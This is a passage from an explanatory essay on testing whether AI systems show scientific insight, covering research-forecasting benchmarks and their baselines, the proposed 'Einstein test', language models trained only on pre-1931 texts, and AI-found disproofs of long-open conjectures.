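| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.55 | 13% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 4.65 | 24% / 10% |
| Paraphrase | 10.00 | 9.79 | 100% / 100% |

GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 0.92 points when GPT-5 was the judge, but by only 0.12 when Claude was. Ajith and colleagues are not worried about the choice of judge, because the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.97. But the paraphrase scores far above everything else with both judges, and that alone would produce a high correlation. GPT-5 may detect real similarities that Claude misses, or it may give higher scores to text like its own. Claude didn't judge the agent, but if the agent's score fell as GPT-5's did, the 27% would drop to about 12%.

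People also have trouble with these comparisons. In an earlier version of their study, Li and colleagues had eight annotators decide whether ideas matched later papers. Agreement was only 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What the tester gives away

The models in the main comparison received the target's real influential references. Ajith and colleagues varied this input in a smaller experiment. GPT-5 scored 5.62 when given the roughly three most influential references per paper, and 4.74 when given the same number picked at random from the paper's full list. Using the influential references instead of random ones therefore added 0.88 points, about as much as upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5. With the full list of about 35 references, GPT-5 scored 6.89, its highest score in any of these experiments.

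A real forecaster has no such list. In the task called prior work selection, a system is given a future paper's authors and their previous work, and must pick out that paper's influential references from all the earlier papers in the collection. Its picks are scored by R-precision, which for a paper with three influential references is the share of the system's top three picks that are among them.

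The GPT-5 agent scored 0.07, and a ranking program that Claude Opus 4.7 had spent 12 hours improving by trial and error scored 0.06. Both scores amount to about one correct pick in fifteen. A rule that ranked papers by how often the authors had cited them before scored 0.05, so the authors' citation habits explain most of this small success.

A low score here means that the 5.86 came from a situation no forecaster would be in. A model that had to find its own starting papers would usually pick different ones, and would probably end up with a different paper. The low score doesn't prove that the systems choose papers badly, since the ones they picked might have led to equally good work.

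Giving a model the research question can raise its score more than giving it earlier papers. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a research question, some earlier papers, or both, and scored each proposal by its similarity to the closest later paper. A language model had written the questions from the target papers, with instructions to leave out the key ideas. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, scored 51.3 with only the papers, 62.6 with only the question, and 63.0 with both. The papers added little once the model had the question, at least until Wang and colleagues trained it to use them better.

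*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers in the target's bibliography, without the question or any hint about which references were important. The test is also more recent, with 643 targets from a 2026 machine-learning conference and five *Nature* journals, and models released between February and July 2026. Each model proposed five hypotheses per paper, and other models judged whether each one matched the real idea. Match rates ranged from 3.4% to 15.0% depending on the model and the field, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 13.3%.

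Chen and colleagues then combined the four best models. Each model proposed five hypotheses, which it could revise after the others criticised them. The models then voted in a tournament, using only the bibliography, to pick five winners from the twenty. The winners matched the real idea 36.0% of the time. The rate was still 31.1% on papers that first appeared after every model's training text ended, so memory can't explain most of the matches.

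This is a large improvement, and it came partly from discarding ideas, which Boden considered the hardest part of combining them. The models may have shown some research taste by recognising the most promising of the twenty ideas. But Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies have similar ideas, so a vote among them may simply favour the most expected one. Because the field often does what is expected, this would raise the match rate even if no model had judged what was true or valuable. Checking whether the tournament also helps on surprising targets could distinguish between these explanations.

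### A simulated year of research

Ajith and colleagues also linked their tasks to simulate a year of AI research, starting on 1 October 2024. Each simulated day, a program decided how many papers would appear, put together teams of authors and chose influential references for each team. GPT-5 then wrote the titles and abstracts. The new papers joined the literature, so later teams could build on them. The simulation produced about 250 papers a day, and Ajith and colleagues ran it six times.

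The simulated papers were less varied than the real papers of the same months. They also became less novel over the year when compared with the growing simulated literature. This decline mostly disappeared when they were compared with only the literature from before the simulation, which means the new papers were increasingly repeating each other. The program had chosen more varied authors and references than real teams did, so the sameness seems to have come from what GPT-5 did with them.

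A system that always predicts the most likely next paper would produce this pattern. If a field spends 60% of its effort on one popular kind of project and 2% on each of 20 others, someone who always guesses the popular kind will be right 60% of the time, but their guesses will cover only one of the 21 kinds.

James Evans, who worked on both this benchmark and the "alien" hypotheses, told the University of Chicago that such forecasts show how the science we are likely to get differs from the science we want. The simulation may exaggerate the problem because GPT-5 wrote each paper separately. In the experiment by Artiles and colleagues, Claude's ideas became far more varied once it had access to its earlier ones.

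### Obvious and surprising targets

Hits on surprising targets are stronger evidence of insight, as the earlier odds calculation showed. A new set of invented hit rates shows how much this matters over a whole test:

| | Obvious target | Surprising target |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-follower's hit rate | 30% | 2% |
| Insightful system's hit rate | 40% | 10% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.33 | 5 |
| Probability of insight after one hit, starting from 50% | 57% | 83% |

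A hit on a surprising target favours insight five to one, even though the insightful system misses nine times out of ten.

Testing a system on more targets helps distinguish insight from trend-following, but each obvious target adds little evidence. Hitting 40 of 100 obvious targets is about 10 times as likely for the insightful system as for the trend-follower, while hitting 10 of 100 surprising targets is about 4,600 times as likely. Surprising targets therefore make a better test of insight despite the much lower score, provided that the testers know how often a trend-follower would hit them.

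An average over obvious and surprising targets can completely hide the difference between an insightful system and a trend-follower. Suppose a test has 90 obvious targets and 10 surprising ones. The insightful system in the table would hit 36 obvious targets and 1 surprising one, or 37 in total. A trend-follower that hit 41% of the obvious targets, somewhat more than the one in the table, and the same 2% of the surprising ones would also hit about 37.

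The judge's mistakes distort the comparison more when targets are surprising. If the judge wrongly accepts 3% of misses, the trend-follower's hit rate rises from 2% to about 5% and the insightful system's from 10% to about 13%, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to 2.6. Leaks have a similar effect, since a system that remembers the answer will get a surprising target as easily as an obvious one. People should check each hit on a surprising target by hand, which is feasible because there are so few.

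### What a useful score would report

A score needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change what it seems to show. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions. When they asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, none of the six models got more than 53% right. Always answering "No" would have got 57%. (This comparison is a little harsh. The models' results average over each question and its negation, which takes away the advantage of giving the same answer every time. It is safer to say that they did about as well as a coin.)

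The same models looked much better when they had to pick which of four methods would make an advance possible. GPT-5.4 got 79% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Someone who knew only which methods were in fashion would presumably beat 25%, so that person's score would be a better baseline. When the models had to propose a method without seeing options, the best average for closeness to the real one was 3.3 out of 10. The judge rated the proposals as fairly feasible, at 4.8 to 6.0, so many of them were plausible plans that differed from what the researchers did.

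It isn't obvious how to build a good trend-following baseline for whole proposals, but one simple candidate is a forecaster that is given only the general direction of a field. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a match rate of 76% when it read only a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, and 49% when it read up to 20 recent abstracts instead. The summaries covered more papers, and they may also have led to vaguer ideas. Still, a paragraph about the field's direction was enough for most of the hits, so a system that reads papers closely should beat this baseline by a clear margin before anyone credits it with insight.

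Another possible baseline is a small model trained to match the field, like the one He-Yueya and colleagues used to beat Gemini 3 Pro. Even before training, that model (Qwen3-4B) scored about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is much better at science by almost any other standard, so the test probably doesn't measure scientific ability very well. The trained model takes little compute to run, and a more capable system that can't beat it has not shown much research insight.

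The results also need to be split by how surprising the targets were. In the co-author task of Ajith and colleagues, the best method had an R-precision of 0.34, against 0.28 for listing the people with whom the first author had published most often. Every method had a success rate close to zero for first-time collaborators, so nearly all of the score came from predicting that people would keep working with the same colleagues. The test by Artiles and colleagues showed a similar gap, with 72% of familiar combinations recovered and 2% of new ones.

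Sorting whole papers by surprise is harder, but language models offer one way to do it. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured how well models could predict the text of more than 2 million papers published shortly after the models' training ended. A model gives each word (or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If three words get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. Most papers had moderate perplexity and a few had very high perplexity. Papers that scientists had singled out as surprising breakthroughs tended to have higher perplexity than others, and the five models' scores agreed closely on which papers were surprising.

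A tester could compute perplexity for every target in advance and report the hit rate separately for, say, the most surprising tenth. The measure is imperfect because strange wording also raises perplexity, so a dull paper could end up in that group. The tester should use a model whose training ended before the targets appeared, or a famous breakthrough will look predictable.

A simpler way is to sort the targets by whether the trend-following baseline hits them. If the baseline hits 300 of 1,000 targets and a new system hits 400, the new system may only be better at following trends. It is more informative to count the new system's hits among the 700 targets the baseline missed. Some of those hits will be lucky matches, so the tester should also run the baseline a second time and count how many of the same 700 it hits. If the second run hits 50 and the new system hits 120, the 70 extra hits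 are worth reading closely.

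## Whether models can reach historical breakthroughs from earlier knowledge

Relativity and quantum theory are among the most surprising targets for a rediscovery test, so rediscovering either would be strong evidence of insight. Wolf wanted tests that would show, among other things, whether a model can challenge what it learned in training and make general proposals from tiny hints. Conceptual breaks are rare in new papers, so some researchers have turned to history for their targets. These tests are difficult because every modern language model has been trained on text about Einstein.

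### The Einstein test

In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed a procedure they call the Einstein test. A developer first gives the testers the design of an AI system and the details of its training. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and collects all the knowledge that existed before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers check that the system has learned from nothing else.

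Next, the testers tell the system which problems the scientists of the time were stuck on. A team of experts then acts as the system's research assistant. If the system requests data from an experiment that was possible at the time, the team supplies it. If the experiment was impossible at the time, the system can design a different one, and the team makes sure that someone carries it out. The test ends when the system reports success, gives a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

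This proposed test is much harder than the one by Ajith and colleagues, which supplies a short list of the right papers. A system also can't pass by making hundreds of guesses, because a single wrong answer ends the test. The proposal doesn't specify how much time a system gets or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

A problem description can easily give away part of the answer. The five proposers warn about this, but in their own example for special relativity, the testers ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. No experiment had shown time dilation before 1905. Einstein derived it from his theory, so a physicist who learned in 1904 that moving clocks run slow would already have had a large part of the answer.

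Choosing the data can also hint at the answer. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, points out that scientists have to agree on what counts as data before they can look for patterns in it. In the Einstein test, a committee that knows the outcome decides much of what counts as data. Including every failed experiment and forgotten theory of the period would reduce the problem.

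Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a simpler version at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could rediscover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis thinks this would test for general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature.

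### Models that have read only old texts

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1904 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A model playing a physicist of 1904 might never mention Einstein but still pick out the speed of light as the important clue, because its training data includes later physics.

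Researchers have trained new models on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM and restricted the answers used in its later training to vocabulary found in historical documents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained their model on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

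The table compares these models with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The last column is parameters times tokens, a rough measure of the computation used in training.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (Machina Mirabilis = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1 |
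| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 5 |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 2019 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 720 |

Even talkie used only about a fifteenth as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-3 is tiny compared with the leading models of 2026.

These models are also weak at the kind of writing that the test requires. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the score depended on the probabilities they gave to different answers, but commercial models did much better when they had to write their own answers. The test requires models to write out a new theory, so those that haven't seen the answer are at a disadvantage, and the commercial models that write better have all been trained on text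 that includes it.

### Quantum theory from Victorian texts

Hla wanted to see whether Machina Mirabilis could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. Zhang reports that Hla gave it descriptions of phenomena that scientists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

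The model's best answer about the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta, but Einstein also gave the energy of each quantum as E = hf, where f is the light's frequency and h is a constant. If an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, it can leave with at most hf − W of energy. Brighter light therefore releases more electrons without making them faster, while light of a higher frequency makes them faster. Neither the formula nor these predictions follow from the idea of separate pulses alone.

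The model may also have picked up the idea of pulses from its training text. In the late 1890s, the physicist George Stokes described the newly discovered X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, the medium thought to carry light. A model that applied Stokes's description to ordinary light would sound close to quantum theory.

Most of the other answers failed. The model produced plausible physical language but mostly imitated old texts, without showing that it understood how the phenomena were related. It answered well only occasionally, and in the Einstein test the first wrong answer would have ended the attempt.

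Hla's prompts also contributed to the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists in 1900 knew of 50 unexplained results, and that a system has a 2% chance of choosing the photoelectric effect to work on. If it then has a 5% chance of finding the right explanation, its overall chance is 0.1% (0.02 × 0.05). A prompt that names the effect raises this to 5%, making success 50 times as likely.

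Text from before 1900 lacks part of the evidence that made the photoelectric effect so puzzling. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light doesn't make the electrons faster. The Einstein test handles this well, since a system could request that measurement and the team would supply it. Requesting it would itself be a good sign, and a tester who puts Lenard's result in the prompt loses the chance to see whether the system would request it.

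### The world after 1930

Levine and colleagues want to know whether historical models can anticipate later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They reported no rediscovery result when they introduced talkie in April 2026, but they had tried a simpler test of foresight.

They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was according to the model, in bits per byte of text. A byte is roughly one letter. A 100-byte description that scores 1 has a probability of 1 in 2^100, and each extra 0.1 makes it about 1,000 times less probable. Events after 1930 scored higher than earlier ones, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the scores levelled off.

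It's hard to tell how much of this reflects foresight, because an unfamiliar name or a new word can make a description surprising even if the event was easy to foresee. The model's own predictions were not impressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it doubted that there would be a second world war and imagined 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Many well-informed people in 1930 also failed to predict the war, though.

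Some later knowledge got into talkie even though a program filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list several laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang reports that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

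Such leaks are hard to prevent. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and an old book may have a new introduction. AI programs that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues avoided them. If 0.01% of talkie's 260 billion tokens came from after 1930, that would equal 260 books of 100,000 tokens each, and one popular science book could be enough to spoil a test on a famous discovery.

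Talkie also learned to hold a conversation partly from modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held artificial conversations with it. Levine and colleagues say that this inevitably shapes its behaviour, and the smaller version ended up talking in listicles. Strictly speaking, this training would disqualify Talkie from the Einstein test, which allows no outside knowledge.

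Later knowledge that leaks into the training data makes a model's success hard to interpret, but it can't explain a failure, since it should help the model. Stricter filtering that deletes every text containing modern-sounding phrases might also delete real early papers that were ahead of their time, which a historical model needs.

### What a small model's failure shows

Levine and colleagues tested how much the old texts limited talkie's performance by training a second model, with the same design and amount of compute, on modern web pages. The second model did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The researchers suspect that poor scans explain part of the rest. In another experiment, models trained on raw machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same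 texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

They also gave historical models a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new programs. Larger models did better, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That requires some grasp of inverse operations, but far less insight than discovering special relativity.

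A model the size of Hla's would fail to rediscover quantum theory whether or not much larger models could. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that some language model could make such a discovery from earlier knowledge. Hla's model might fail 98% of the time even if another model could succeed, and it would always fail if none could. Its failure should therefore lower our estimate only from 50% to 49.5%.

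Testers could learn more from a model's failure if they first checked that it could do the ordinary physics of its time. If a model trained only on pre-1900 text can't solve problems from an 1895 textbook, its failure to invent quantum theory isn't evidence about conceptual breaks. Failure would be more informative if the model solved nearly all of those problems and still couldn't make progress on the photoelectric effect.

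A shortage of historical text may soon limit how large historical models can get. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Zhang mentions, among other AI results, the disproof in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The language of the texts also matters for relativity. Talkie's training text is almost all in English, while Einstein, Planck and Lorentz published much of their important work in German, and Poincaré wrote in French.

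### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Another way to test for conceptual breaks is to train a model on observations instead of books. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn something like Newton's law.

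Researchers simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the positions of the planets and their suns at regular intervals. The model learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then gave it a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on a planet at different points, and had it predict the force elsewhere. In Newton's law, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. The model's predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. The best formula also changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

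Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general method, which the board game Othello illustrates. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that keeps track of the board should treat both sequences alike when it learns something new, and it should be able to treat different positions differently. To check this, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on small sets of examples in which each position had a random label, 0 or 1, and looked at how it labelled other sequences. The model tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, although two different boards can allow the same moves. Its original training had only required it to predict legal moves.

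Zahavy (2026) cites the orbit experiment in *LLMs can't jump* as evidence that models find shortcuts instead of causes. This is a fair reading, but the simulation gave little advantage to a model that found causes. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other because it was so small. Without it, each planet follows Kepler's laws exactly, so knowing Newton's law wouldn't have improved the model's predictions. The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't require a deeper theory, but it is weaker evidence about what a language model that has read physics books can do.

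The model's design also makes a difference. If a transformer is given a planet's whole past path, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Restricting it to the most recent positions makes this harder, and makes it more likely to use Newton's approach of calculating the next step from the current state. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network that did recover Newton's law of gravity, using 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons. But its designers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, along with the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. The network succeeded in finding one missing law after people had supplied most of the theory around it.

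Collins makes a similar complaint about BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws. BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted those laws, so it didn't have to separate the pattern from measurement errors.

Invented universes avoid some of these problems because no book describes them, so even the newest models can be tested on them. In one trial in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an AI agent had to work out the laws of a two-dimensional world. It found that gravity there weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r², and correctly explained that this is because field lines spread out over a circle, whose circumference grows as r, rather than a sphere, whose area grows as r². But it completely missed a steady northward push on every object, which the testers called an ether, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10. The agent had adapted a standard textbook argument to a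 strange setting but overlooked an effect that no textbook would have suggested. One trial can't show how common this is, but more tests of this kind could do so fairly quickly.

### Zahavy's argument about the missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the way language models work prevents them from making discoveries like Einstein's. He starts from three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Peirce described. Suppose an infection causes a rash. We use deduction when we know a patient has the infection and conclude that a rash will appear. We use induction when we see many infected patients with rashes and infer the general rule. We use abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, when we see a rash and conclude that the patient probably has the infection.

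Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that scientific revolutions also need abduction. His example is general relativity. Physicists already knew that all objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, this is because two kinds of mass are equal, one that determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object and one that determines how strongly the object resists acceleration. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory didn't explain it.

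In 1907, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. This equivalence principle explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal.

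Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced this idea because Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a hypothetical planet they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. A system that only reduces its prediction errors would have had little reason to rebuild physics. Deduction couldn't have produced the idea either, because it works from existing premises and the equivalence principle was a new one.

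Zahavy thinks that Einstein made his breakthrough by simulating a physical experience, and that models trained on text lack the connection to the physical world that this requires. He suggests giving AI systems a simulated world to act in, where they could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's 1915 physical assumptions. He thinks it might also have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations but gave them up because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find a mistake like that. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific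 revolutions but world models might*, he also accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. The limit he claims is on inventing a cause that nobody has yet described in words.

### How well the argument holds up

Machines can already find some missing premises. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes AI-Noether, a program that looks for the assumption needed to complete a derivation. In one test, it received Kepler's third law and the basic equations for two bodies on circular orbits, without the law of gravity. If the bodies have masses m₁ and m₂, are a distance D apart and circle their common centre at a rate ω, those equations give the force between them as

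F = m₁m₂Dω² / (m₁ + m₂)

Kepler's third law gives ω² = G(m₁ + m₂)/D³. Substituting this for ω² leaves F = Gm₁m₂/D², which is the missing law of gravity.

This is abduction in Peirce's sense, since the program reasons from a known result to the premise that would explain it. But it is an easy case, because the equations already contained a term for the gravitational force and the program only had to find a formula for it. Zahavy can reasonably reply that Einstein did not start with a set of equations in which only one was missing.

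A better reply to Zahavy's claim that Einstein had no errors to learn from is that a contradiction between good theories is also an error. Newton's theory predicted the planets' positions extremely well, but it implied that gravity acts instantly across any distance. After 1905, this conflicted with special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find such contradictions, though he answers that finding one doesn't tell you how to fix it. This is true, but the contradiction would show that a new theory of gravity was needed, which makes the remaining step smaller. A system could then try many candidate principles and check what followed from each, even if it never imagined a person falling off a roof, as Einstein did.

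The claim about physical experience rests mostly on Einstein's own descriptions of how he thought. These are good evidence about Einstein, but they don't show that nobody could reach the equivalence principle another way. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was already well documented, and wondering why two quantities are always equal doesn't require physical experience. Zahavy also accepts that in mathematics, the experience behind a new idea may be of abstract structures instead of the physical world. If so, we need a reason why physics should be different, and he doesn't test a model to see whether it is.

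Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, make the same complaint more cautiously. They think AI systems for physics lack the ability to ask the right questions and invent the right principles, but that researchers could add this skill. They also note that AI has developed in the opposite order to physics. Physicists began by predicting patterns and later found general principles. Early AI systems looked for explicit equations, while the most prominent recent ones make excellent predictions without giving an understandable theory.

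The historical models are a weak test of Zahavy's argument. When Hla put Einstein's elevator in the prompt, he supplied the step that Zahavy thinks models can't take. That left only the derivation, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly do, but Hla's model still failed. It was probably too weak for either part of the task.

Hassabis's choice of 1911 causes a similar problem. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review of relativity, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A complete scientific library from 1911 therefore contains the jump that Zahavy considers essential. Deriving the full theory from that library would still be extraordinary, since it took Einstein four more years. But to test whether a model can make the jump itself, a tester would have to use only text from before the 1907 review and leave falling people and elevators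 out of the prompt.

### Others who came close to relativity

Relativity is less of a lone achievement than its reputation suggests. Before Einstein's 1905 paper, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity. Its central equation converts the time t of an event at position x into the time t′ for an observer moving at speed v:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

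Here c is the speed of light. For a spaceship travelling at 60% of that speed, the square root is 0.8, so its clock advances 8 years while 10 years pass on Earth. Poincaré called t′ a "fictitious time", as Zahavy recounts. Einstein broke with the past by treating it as real time, which meant that there is no single time for everyone.

This exposes a weakness in the Einstein test. A system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery. Suppose a system trained on texts from before 1904 produced the same equations as Einstein but described t′ as a convenient fiction. It could pass even though it had missed the conceptual break. Zhang reports that Mullainathan thinks AI systems should also be judged on how simple their theories are and how much they explain. Einstein's version would beat Poincaré's on those criteria, since it needs no ether. But someone would have to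 judge that, which would make the test somewhat less objective.

General relativity also had a near-co-discoverer, the mathematician David Hilbert. In November 1915, Einstein knew that Hilbert was working on the same equations, and he sent the Prussian Academy a new paper every week for four weeks. The third correctly explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the final equations. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory in Göttingen that summer, so he started from Einstein's physical principles. His success suggests that a brilliant mathematician could find the equations once someone else had supplied the principles, which fits Zahavy's view that the last stage was mostly deduction.

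As with other multiple discoveries, a close race doesn't make the achievement ordinary. Only a few people could have competed with Einstein in 1915. But rediscovering different parts of general relativity would be evidence of different abilities. A system that derived the final equations from the principles of 1913 would show great mathematical skill, but on a problem that others were about to solve. Reaching the equivalence principle from texts published before 1907 would be much better evidence of insight, because nobody else is known to have been close to it. A tester could score the two parts separately, and a system might well derive the equations first, even though they look harder.

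## What AI solutions to long-open problems show about originality

Unsolved problems avoid the main difficulty of historical tests. No text contains the solution, so testers can use the most capable systems instead of small models trained on old books. In 2026, AI systems settled many famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including these four:

| Conjecture | Dates from | What experts thought | Outcome in 2026 |
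|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | Most believed it | False (May) |
| 3SUM and APSP hypotheses | 1990s and 2000s | Much of a field relied on them | False (October) |
| Unique Games | 2002 | They disagreed | True (October) |
| Polynomial Hirsch | 2010 or earlier | They disagreed | False (November) |

### Equal distances in the plane

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if one picks a distance that occurs often in the grid and shrinks the grid until that distance is one unit. A point in a large grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². It has 24 others at distance √325, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways. Larger grids allow each point to have more points at the chosen distance, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that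 the same limit on growth holds for every arrangement.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Each point of a square grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, which behave like grids in many dimensions, and projected those grids onto the plane. Its new step was letting the number system become more complicated as the number of points grew. Mathematicians already knew how to build suitable towers of number systems and had used them to design codes and pack spheres.

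The improvement is tiny. Will Sawin, a number theorist, later raised the number of partners per point to roughly n^0.014, according to *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America. At that rate, doubling the number of partners takes about 3 × 10²¹ times as many points. But the conjecture is still false, because it ruled out every fixed exponent above zero.

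OpenAI's model produced the argument in one attempt, given only the problem. People then checked and simplified it. For example, the model had used several prime numbers, and Sawin noticed that one was enough.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the idea because finding it required an unlikely combination. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know a specialised part of number theory. If each condition held for one good mathematician in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 10,000.

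Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the planetary-orbit experiment, judged the disproof a conceptual advance built from existing ideas. In Boden's terms, it is mostly a combination, but experts' beliefs made that combination unlikely. A trend-follower would have predicted more attempts to prove the conjecture.

The success was probably not a fluke, because a different company's model has since repeated much of it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the model carried partial results and failed attempts forward and arrived at the same central construction. However, the people who set up the run chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they knew a solution existed.

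### A fast algorithm from old parts

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between each pair of n places, and its textbook algorithms take about n³ steps. After decades of work had produced only slight improvements, researchers hypothesised that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They then used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

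*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The hypotheses allowed no reduction in the exponents, so even these small reductions were enough. Nobody will use the algorithm to save time, because n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n² for a million numbers and the algorithm's overheads are enormous. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended.

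The crucial step is a faster way to fill in part of a table. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and 16 products, and a customer-by-customer table shows how many products each pair of customers have both bought. We need only 250,000 of the table's million entries. Comparing 16 products for each of those entries takes 4 million steps. Fast matrix multiplication fills in the whole table in roughly a million steps, but wastes work on entries we don't need.

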